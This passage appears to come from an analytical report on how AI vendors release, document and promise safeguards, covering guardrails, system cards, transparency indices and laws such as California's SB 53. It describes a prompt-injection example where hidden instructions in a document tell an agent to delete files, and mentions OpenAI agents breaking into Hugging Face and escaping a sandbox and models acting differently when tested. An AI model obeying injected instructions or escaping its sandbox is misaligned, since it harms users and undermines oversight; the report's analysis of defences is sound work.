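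The October 2024 documentation matches the descriptions, listing the setting that blocks low, medium and high severity as the strictest. The June 2026 page's troubleshooting advice matches the labels, suggesting that a High setting may be blocking too much. A customer who chose High for the strongest protection might therefore get the weakest. The agent in Microsoft's example has either looser or stricter checks on messages than its model does, depending on whether the descriptions or the labels are right, and its tool calls go unscanned in both cases.

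Some controls have no effect on agents, even when a customer adds them to a guardrail and assigns that guardrail to an agent. These include groundedness detection and spotlighting, a technique that marks text from outside sources so that the model is less likely to treat it as instructions. Yet Microsoft's documentation for the guided setup, from the same month, says that Foundry will enable spotlighting for an agent that calls external tools. One of the pages may be out of date, but a developer following the guided setup could believe that the agent had a defence against prompt injection that, according to the overview, it lacked.

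The override rule is reasonable because two agents can share a model but need different limits, for example if one helps novelists write crime fiction and the other answers employees' questions about leave. But Microsoft could apply the stricter control at each point unless an administrator agrees to loosen it, so that customers don't weaken a guardrail by accident.

Microsoft gives administrators some ways to enforce and monitor safeguards. In May 2026 it documented policies that require minimum guardrails on every model in a subscription. This minimum would not help much if it applied only to models and an agent's guardrail could replace it. In November Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* introduced a dashboard that shows administrators whether an individual agent meets company policy, including requirements for filters and protection against prompt injection.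 The dashboard will most benefit large companies with staff to watch it.

### Amazon, Google and OpenAI

The release stage of Amazon's main filter carries stronger guarantees than that of Microsoft's agent guardrails. Amazon Bedrock, a platform for building with models from several companies, became generally available in September 2023. The filter, Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, followed about seven months later, in April 2024. According to Ghoshal, it covered standard models, customised models and agents, but a feature for removing personal information was still in development.

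Ghoshal reports that Amazon said the guardrails could block up to 85% of harmful content. That figure is a maximum, so a guardrail that blocked only 40% would still be consistent with Amazon's claim.

On the same day, Amazon made its Titan Image Generator generally available, with an invisible watermark in every image, but the tool for detecting the watermark was only entering preview. The watermark can't help a journalist check whether a photograph is fake unless the journalist can detect it, so the more useful part of the safeguard was still unfinished when the image generator launched.

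Amazon has since made its guardrails more flexible. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (April 2025) introduced a detect mode that lets customers see what a guardrail would do before they rely on it. Customers could also choose to check only prompts or only replies rather than both, which had been the default. The announcement contains no guarantee about uptime or what happens if a guardrail fails.

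Amazon's newest checks were at an early stage in late 2026. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) describes two checks, announced on 29 November, that take earlier messages into account, which should help against dangerous requests split over several messages. Before an agent uses a tool, the application can block the action, ask the user to confirm it, or just log it.

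Google put a similar check for agents into Preview in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* that a language model compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with rules the company has written in plain English. In one of Google's examples, an agent reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete a folder of drafts. The check blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

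The check against the user's request is on by default, so it works even if the company hasn't written any rules. But it skips streamed replies, and Google warns that the verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them. Google recommends testing the check in a dry run first and using it alongside other controls. Like other Google Cloud previews, it would normally come without a service-level agreement (SLA).

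OpenAI offers developers a moderation service, called separately from the model, that judges whether text or images are harmful. Developers decide in their own code what happens if the service doesn't respond, so there is no vendor default that lets requests through, as there is with Microsoft. However, a developer can forget to call the service at all.

| Safeguard | Stage | When content can pass unchecked |
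|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, built-in filters | On by default in Azure OpenAI | The filter is down or too slow |
| Microsoft, agent guardrails | Preview in June 2026 | The guardrail has no controls for tool calls |
| Amazon, Bedrock Guardrails | Generally available since April 2024 | The customer checks only prompts or only replies |
| Amazon, session-aware checks | Gated preview in November 2026 | The developer hasn't been given access or doesn't call them |
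| Google, tool-call check | Preview in November 2026 | The reply is streamed |
| OpenAI, moderation service | Separate from the model | The developer doesn't call it or ignores the result |

At all three cloud platforms, filters for harmful text were more mature than checks on what agents do, or had at least been available for longer. This fits the view that companies need experience with a new kind of product before they can finish its safeguards. That view is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's decision to call its agents ready for production while the checks designed for them were not.

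### Promises about uptime and promises about results

Vendors promise customers almost nothing about the results of either their models or their filters. A service-level agreement for a model typically covers the model's availability, not the accuracy of its answers. If the bank's chatbot misquotes an interest rate, the model has still met its uptime target. Likewise, a filter that runs all month but misses half the harmful requests has met its uptime target, if it has one.

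Vendors present generally available agents as ready for production and often guarantee their availability in an SLA, but they do neither for guardrails in preview. Microsoft's built-in filters are a standard part of a finished product, but the product is designed to keep running without them.

A vendor would have difficulty guaranteeing a filter's results. Attackers change their methods, and the vendor and the customer might disagree about whether a message was harmful. The catch rate also depends on what people send. A filter that stops 95% of crude threats may stop a much smaller share of requests disguised as fiction. A vendor could promise a minimum score on a fixed, published test, but attackers could study the test, and the vendor would have a reason to tune the filter to it.

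A promise that the filter will run is much easier to make. The vendor could commit to checking 99.9% of requests and pay credits for any shortfall. Developers can already calculate the share of requests that Microsoft's filter missed by dividing the number of responses with its error flag by the total. Such a promise would give the vendor a financial reason to keep the filter running.

Customers value these safeguards, which gives vendors another reason to improve them. *Announcing General Availability of Azure AI Content Safety* (Louise_Han, 2023) describes a chatbot trial with 1,500 students and 150 teachers in South Australia. Simon Chapman of the state's education department called the filter "a must-have" and said the department could not have moved so quickly without it. Microsoft chose the testimonial, but a school system would plausibly refuse a chatbot with no filter. The trial had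 finished by the time the filter became generally available, so the schools had relied on a preview.

Hyoun Park, an analyst at Amalgam Insights, told Ghoshal that the "real money in AI" would be in areas such as governance, trust and security, and that Amazon needed guardrails at least as good as its rivals'. If Park is right, competition for business customers should speed up the release of some safeguards. There is little sign of this in Microsoft's record on agents. Its controls on tool calls protect the buyer, but they entered preview six months after the agents became generally available.

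Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment comes closest to a promise about results. Microsoft defends customers who meet certain conditions against copyright claims over what its models produce. According to Microsoft's documentation, one condition may be that customers use a filter that detects code copied from public repositories. Customers then have a financial reason to keep the filter on, and Microsoft has a financial reason to make it work, because it may have to pay if the filter misses something and the customer has met the conditions.

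The filter entered preview in September 2024, but Microsoft warned that its index of public code stopped at 6 November 2021, so it couldn't detect code published in the nearly three years since. A customer could have run the filter as instructed and still shipped copied code. If the commitment applied, Microsoft would have had to defend that customer, but customers have no comparable protection when a violence filter fails.

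## Are safeguards documented later or less fully?

Microsoft told customers the cutoff date of its copyright filter's index, but for the safeguards inside a model, customers mostly have to rely on its system card. A card typically reports which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often jailbreaks succeed, and which outsiders helped with the testing. In July 2023 Google and several other companies promised the White House they would publish such reports for major new models. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack the model (quoted in Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

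A report can be late, missing or incomplete. If it is late, outsiders can't check the company's claims while the model is newest and least understood. If it never appears, they can't tell whether the company ran the tests. A report published on launch day may still omit the results that matter. A company can avoid late reports by changing its schedule, but it may have to run new tests to fill in incomplete ones.

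### Late and missing reports in 2024 and 2025

| Model | Released | Safety report | Days between | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 | A card covering every mode, including voice, would follow |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | A card would follow |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | At most 23 | The release was "experimental" |
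| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | – | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | None given |

Some of these explanations are better than others. GPT-4o's voice mode wasn't available in May 2024, so OpenAI had reason to wait before reporting on it, but people were already using the model for text and images. OpenAI first offered Deep Research, a tool that writes long research reports, only to customers paying $200 a month. It published the tool's system card on the day it extended access to cheaper subscriptions, so there was no lag if we count from that wider release.

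Google's delay attracted the most criticism. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The document that appeared two weeks later was six pages long. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google called the model a preview and said a fuller technical report would come with the final version. The preview label therefore postponed the safety documentation, even though Google was already promoting the model to a large group of ordinary users, American college students.

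Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the six pages "meager". They lacked detailed results from testers who had tried to get dangerous answers out of the model, such as instructions for biological weapons. Bankston suggested that Google either hadn't finished its testing or had adopted a policy of withholding results until the model reached all its users. Google said it had tested the model beforehand, which counts against the first explanation, though nobody outside the company could check this. The time needed for writing doesn't explain much either, since a company that has its test results can write six pages in a few days.

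OpenAI's reason for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1 was that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. If a stronger model stays below a danger threshold, a weaker one probably does too, and OpenAI published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini two days after it released GPT-4.1. But Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which did have a safety report. A safety report on a stronger model also can't show how well a weaker one refuses harmful requests, because refusals depend on each model's own training.

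xAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote in July that xAI appeared to have skipped the report entirely, but a card dated 20 August later appeared. Outsiders often can't tell a missing report from a late one until the late one arrives.

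Meanwhile, users had found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views when asked for its own opinion on subjects such as Israel and Palestine, a fault that a model card could have disclosed. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said.

All of these companies gave customers evidence of their models' capabilities without delay. Google claimed at launch that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", three weeks before it published any detailed safety results. This is the order we would expect if the competition argument is correct.

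### What companies published in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing long reports on the day they released or announced their leading models.

| Model | Safety report | Length or contents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Same day, 7 April | 244 pages |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | Card dated 7 April | Malicious use, loss of control, dangerous capabilities |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | Card dated May | 7 pages |
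| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | Card listed for July | In Free Systems' collection |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Same day, 3 September | About 28,000 words |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Card listed for September | In Free Systems' collection |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Report dated October, the month of general release | More than 90 pages |

Two of these entries come from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns AI companies' safety documents into trading cards so readers can compare them. It covers 28 models from nine developers, including the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. The site gives dates only by month, so a report published three weeks after its model could show the same month, and readers can't tell whether Meta and Moonshot AI published theirs on launch day.

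OpenAI published some safety information about Astra on 1 September, two days before it released the model. This covered the safeguards against cyber abuse, the plans for monitoring, and what both would mean for users. In 2024, GPT-4o's system card came out 87 days after the model.

A document's length is a poor measure of its quality. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that much of the material needs to be there in case something goes wrong but looks "exactly the way you would expect", and he tried to skip it. A two-page document that gave a filter's catch rate and over-blocking rate could be more useful to a developer than fifty pages on how the company thinks about risk.

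A card's contents show what its developer worries about. In OpenAI's Astra card, about 50 pages cover alignment and monitorability, which is how well people or other software can tell what a model is doing. The main section on robustness has four pages on jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI had reason to emphasise alignment because its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, but a business that wants to connect Astra to its email may care more about robustness.

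Long reports from different companies are also hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), who helped make the trading cards, found in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often test different things. Even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions of it or give their models different tools. Some important claims have no common measure. OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model", for example, but a buyer can't look up a rival's score for alignment.

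Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, a model most people couldn't use, is the longest in the table at 244 pages. Google's report on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it put into its chatbot, its search engine and five other products or services, is seven pages long. These companies seem to base a report's length on how dangerous they think the model is rather than on how many people will use it. That is sensible for risks such as cyberattacks, where one skilled attacker can do enormous damage, but it works less well for harms that increase with the number of users, such as bad advice to a teenager in distress.

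### Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 4

Google did not give Gemini 3.5 Flash a safety report comparable to those for OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the earlier Gemini 3 Flash card for nine subjects, including known limitations, safety policies and how the company tests for safety. It refers them to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, for risks and safeguards.

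Google's argument for this resembles OpenAI's for GPT-4.1. Google had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, then its most capable model, and found that it reached none of the capability levels that require stronger safeguards. Since 3.5 Flash showed no important new dangerous abilities by comparison, Google was "confident" that it was also unlikely to reach those levels. Google ran extra tests for cybersecurity, where earlier Gemini 3 models had set off an early warning, and reported that 3.5 Flash stayed below the limit. But the card gives no scores from those tests, and Google recommended the model for coding and for business processes that last several weeks.

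The card does contain some new safety results, but they are hard to interpret.

| Automated test | Gemini 3.5 Flash compared with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|
| Safety of text answers | −3.9% |
| Safety across languages | −2.6% |
| Safety of answers about images | 0% |
| Tone of refusals | +8.9% |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.8% |

Google says 3.5 Flash did better than its predecessor on safety, so the minus signs in the first two rows presumably mean fewer violations. The card doesn't give the starting violation rate, so a fall of 3.9, if measured in percentage points, could be from 5% to 1.1%, which would be excellent, or from 40% to 36.1%, which would be alarming. Readers can't work out the rate by adding up the changes from successive cards either, because Google improved its tests and warns that the new results aren't comparable with the old ones.

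The main text describes improvements as blue and regressions as orange, but a footnote describes them as green and yellow. The error is minor, but the company would probably have caught it if it had checked its safety results as carefully as its marketing.

In November 2025 Google published a fuller, separate safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and misalignment. In late July 2026 it was still the only full safety report listed on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page. One reason is that Google had no new flagship model to report on. According to The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule that summer and not yet publicly available.

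Gemini 4 did get a comparable report. Google first gave the Argon model to trusted cyber defenders, without announcing a date for general release, according to *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026). General release followed on 13 October (*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*, 2026). The same day, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a post on the model's safety by two of its staff (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

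Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers much of what critics had found missing from the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, including tests by outsiders, resistance to jailbreaks, and whether the model behaves differently when it notices it is being tested. But it spends about 34 pages assessing how much Argon could help someone who misused it, and only about 13 describing the company's safeguards and testing the ones meant to prevent misuse.

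In 2025 Google told Fortune that it would publish a full safety report "once per model family". Bankston objected that a version adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model. Under Google's policy, the Argon report would also have to serve as the report for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released four weeks later (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

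OpenAI also relies on earlier cards. In December 2025 its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But OpenAI now also publishes new test results for later models in a family. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both have sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health and users under 18. Readers may still need an earlier card to learn how a safeguard works, but they don't have to assume that it works equally well in the new model.

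### Results with and without safeguards

A good report includes tests of a model with and without its safeguards. Suppose a model gives useful help with 4% of dangerous chemistry requests. It may be very capable at chemistry but have safeguards that stop nearly everything, or it may have no safeguards and almost no ability in chemistry. Only the first model becomes dangerous if somebody finds a jailbreak or steals its weights. A test without safeguards would distinguish the two.

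Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed how this works with four real models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the models complied.

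| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | Below 15% |

If a company published only the knowledge results, o1 and GPT-4o would look equally dangerous. The compliance results alone would make o1 look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 knew far more chemistry and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. With both results, GPT-4o stands out as the model that combined high knowledge with weak refusals. Bowen and colleagues stress that this was a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation, and that their thresholds for sorting the models were arbitrary.

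Few companies reported results both with and without safeguards at the time. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3.5, without clearly defining the term, but published no matching results with safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta wrote that it hadn't detected a "meaningful uplift" in what malicious people could do with Llama 3.1, but gave no figures. Alibaba offered basic results with safeguards for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

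The leading companies have improved since then. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has separate sections on the models' dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards, and Google's Argon report has a similar structure. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses both how the model behaves when people try to misuse it and how much it knows about weapons and cyberattacks. Nine months earlier, xAI had released Grok 4 with no report. Gemini 3.5 Flash's card, however, has no weapons results for either capabilities or safeguards, because Google inferred both from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

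Running the same test with and without safeguards is more informative than covering capabilities and safeguards in separate chapters. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it tested new mitigations against prompt injections in its browser extension. Readers could see how serious the problem was and that the mitigations had removed only about half of it.

### Change logs

A system card describes a model's safeguards at one moment, but a company that runs the model on its own servers can change a filter at any time, and developers need to know when it does. Suppose an update reduces the share of harmful requests a filter catches from 95% to 93%. The share that gets through rises from 5% to 7%, a 40% increase. Without a dated record of filter changes, a developer who notices more abuse can't tell whether the filter or the users changed.

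Vendors announce new capabilities with a date, and they usually do the same for safeguards that users can see or buy, which made it possible to date Claude Code's sandbox, ChatGPT's parental controls and Microsoft's Prompt Shields. Safeguards that users don't see are harder to track. Microsoft keeps a dated list of new features for its content filtering service, but the list may not mention when the company retrains an existing filter or changes its threshold. In August 2025, a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum, who doesn't speak for the company, wrote that the content filter had no public change log.

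Other vendors' records are also patchy. Google says its model cards "may be updated from time to time", but the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash gives only a month of publication and no list of revisions. OpenAI's safety website now includes change logs for some cards, such as GPT-6.2's. These logs help readers compare versions of a card, but a company can change a filter without updating the card.

Anthropic published a success rate for the classifier it added to Fable 5 in June 2026, but it made that change under a government order, so the announcement doesn't show that the company reports routine changes the same way.

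Some of the best records cover system prompts. When xAI changed Grok 4's instructions to stop the model searching for Musk's opinions, it posted the details on GitHub, where anyone can see what changed and when. System prompts are easy to publish because they are short and written in plain language. A classifier consists of millions of numbers, so a useful log would have to describe how its behaviour had changed, which would require retesting it after every update.

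The results of such tests can be published after the safeguard is released. OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and recorded the change in its release notes. It published the test results 24 days later, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It was surely better to release the improvement first than to delay it until the report was ready. A late report on a safeguard does less harm than a late report on a new model, because the public already has the protection.

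Safety filters rarely get their own model cards. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, along with a model card giving test results. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) calls this a rare move. The paper, co-written by Margaret Mitchell, who helped invent model cards in 2019, says that online platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified abuse images, and that the classifiers' makers have been slow to publish evidence of how well they work. A platform that doesn't know a classifier's error rate can't estimate how many images it will miss, how many human reviewers it needs, or how many innocent users it might report to the police.

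### What the transparency indices measure

Several groups score companies on what they disclose. The most recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in each of six areas, based on 37 indicators. They used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence goes up to 3 June 2026, so it doesn't include the reports on GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

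| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B− | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | D− |
| xAI | D | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | D− | F | F |

Each of the top three companies did best in information sharing, and no company did worse in it than in risk assessment. But the information sharing grade has little to do with system cards, so these results are weak evidence that companies document their safety work better than they do it. Five of the grade's ten indicators concern voluntary cooperation, including whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Others cover system prompts, incident reports and lobbying. None measures whether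 a company published its safety report on the day of the release.

The risk assessment grade is more relevant because it covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly the company explains them, and whether outsiders checked the results. The leading companies earned only a C+. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company that tests badly from one that tests well but publishes little. It also has to assume that the companies' official reports are true.

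The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about matters such as training data, safeguards and how people use the model. In its 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The fall partly reflects harder questions and the addition of several secretive companies, so it doesn't mean that every developer became less open. The index also covers much more than safety, so a company that describes its safeguards well could still lose many points for secrecy about its training data.

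The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, examined public information about 30 widely used agents. Only four had a system card written for the agent itself, and 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Developers described the agents' capabilities in much more detail. Many agents run on another company's model that has its own system card, but that card can't show whether the agent's sandbox or approval prompts work.

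### Secrecy as a reason for thin documentation

Companies have a good reason to keep some information about safeguards private. Filters are easier to evade when attackers know how they work, unlike ciphers, which are designed to stay secure even if an enemy knows everything except the key. An attacker with a copy of a classifier could privately try thousands of rewordings until one got through, then send only that one to the real system. Publishing a filter's exact rules, or a jailbreak that still works, would help attackers much more than it would help the public.

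International commitments allow companies to withhold some safety information. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to be open about how they assess and manage risks, except where disclosure "would increase risk" or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to share details they couldn't publish with their own governments. But in 2025, Google didn't answer the question when Nolan and Kahn asked whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British or American government's testers, although a yes or no seems unlikely to have helped an attacker.

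Much of what critics ask for would also reveal little about how to defeat a filter, including its overall catch rate, its over-blocking rate, the date of its last update and the names of its outside testers. More detailed results can be riskier. If a company reported that its filter caught 99% of dangerous requests in English but only 60% in Swahili, an attacker would switch to Swahili. A company could reasonably fix that weakness before publishing the figure. OpenAI published test results for its classifier for child abuse images even though few filters have more determined opponents, which suggests that the danger is often manageable.

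Bowen and colleagues propose that companies at least state whether a model without its safeguards crosses a danger threshold set in advance, which would reveal almost nothing to attackers. They also want government institutes to test models without safeguards under strict security. Those tests would give the public an independent check while the details stay unpublished, but people would have to trust the government's testers instead of judging the evidence for themselves.

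Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for publishing late. If Google could safely publish six pages about Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, it could almost certainly have published them in March. Waiting would make sense if the report described a flaw the company was still fixing, but Google didn't give that reason. Secrecy also doesn't explain why the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash gives changes in safety scores but not the scores themselves.

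## Do companies deliver the safeguards they promise?

Publishing safety reports was one of eight promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Companies have also promised to guard their models against theft, set aside computing power for safety research, and build tools for people their products might harm. Until 2026, a company that broke such a promise usually risked little more than criticism.

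### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, with wording taken directly from the commitments. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

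The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored 13%, or four points. Scores on individual questions show more clearly what companies were willing to do in public.

| What the company had promised | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what its model can do | 16 |
| Report what people shouldn't use it for | 15 |
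| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Have testers attack the model in every risk area named | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company earned the point for reporting its model's capabilities, which the researchers attributed to market forces. But OpenAI missed the points for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses, which fits the competition argument.

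Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights from theft. Eleven scored zero, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but eleven zeros and five scores of at most 66.7% can't average more than 20.8%.) A zero is weak evidence of poor security, since companies may keep their defences secret and some signatories mostly don't develop their own models. The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, 34%, is harder to excuse, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

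The commitment said only that companies would work on "protecting children", so the researchers gave a point for any constructive step. Meta got one for working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did to keep it and what they would have done anyway.

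### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted only twelve companies with a published framework. xAI released a draft in time for Paris and said a final version would follow within three months, but it took six.

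The Seoul signatories' most important promise was not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Yet four of the twelve published frameworks did not say when the company would halt development. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

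### Promised resources and tools

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The pledge didn't include computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's total grew fivefold, the whole pledge would equal only 4% of the new total. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. The four-year period runs until July 2027, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

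That same month, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let artists and writers identify their work and say whether the company could train models on it. OpenAI said it aimed to have the tool in place by 2025, but hadn't released it when TechCrunch checked at the start of that January. Identifying every copy of a photograph or song across the internet is difficult, so the delay may have had technical causes. But OpenAI kept training and releasing models in the meantime, leaving creators without the control the tool was meant to give them.

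Companies miss dates for capabilities too.

| Promise | Type | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% of computing power for alignment | Safeguard | July 2027 | Team dissolved in May 2024 |
| OpenAI, Media Manager | Safeguard | By 2025 | Missed |
| xAI, final safety framework | Safeguard | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| OpenAI, parental controls | Safeguard | Early October 2025 | On time |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o's voice mode | Capability | "Coming weeks" from May 2024 | September 2024 for most subscribers |
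| Microsoft, Recall | Capability | June 2024 | April 2025 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT adult mode | Capability | Late 2025 | No launch date by September 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Capability | October 2026 | Shelved |

These eight cases aren't a representative sample, and they don't show that companies miss more deadlines for safeguards than for capabilities. All four capabilities were late at least partly because the company was working on safety. OpenAI, for instance, said it needed more time to teach the voice mode to refuse certain content. The delays to Recall and the voice mode didn't make the public less safe, but when a safeguard is late, the product it was meant to cover is usually already on sale without it.

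OpenAI delivered the parental controls on time, but it had promised them under pressure from the Raine lawsuit, with a deadline only a month away. Its computing pledge covered four years, and nobody outside the company could measure how much of it OpenAI had delivered.

### When promises became law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first law in the United States to regulate the developers of frontier models. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They may not make misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks or how well they are complying. The law mainly addresses disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion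 in damage.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has similarly required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| | California, SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
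| New model | Public report at release | Detailed report to the AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million in Europe, while a single violation in California would cost it no more than $1 million. California's rules help outsiders more, because the public can read the company's framework and compare it with what the company does. In Europe, the AI Office is responsible for much of that checking.

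Neither set of rules lists the exact safeguards a model must have. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 sets a very low minimum, because a company can choose its own safety plan and need only follow it and be honest about it. A company can also change its plan. Lawmakers had a reason not to list required filters, since a list written in 2025 would have been out of date within a year. But a law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less or to be vague.

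### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A High model can remove major obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

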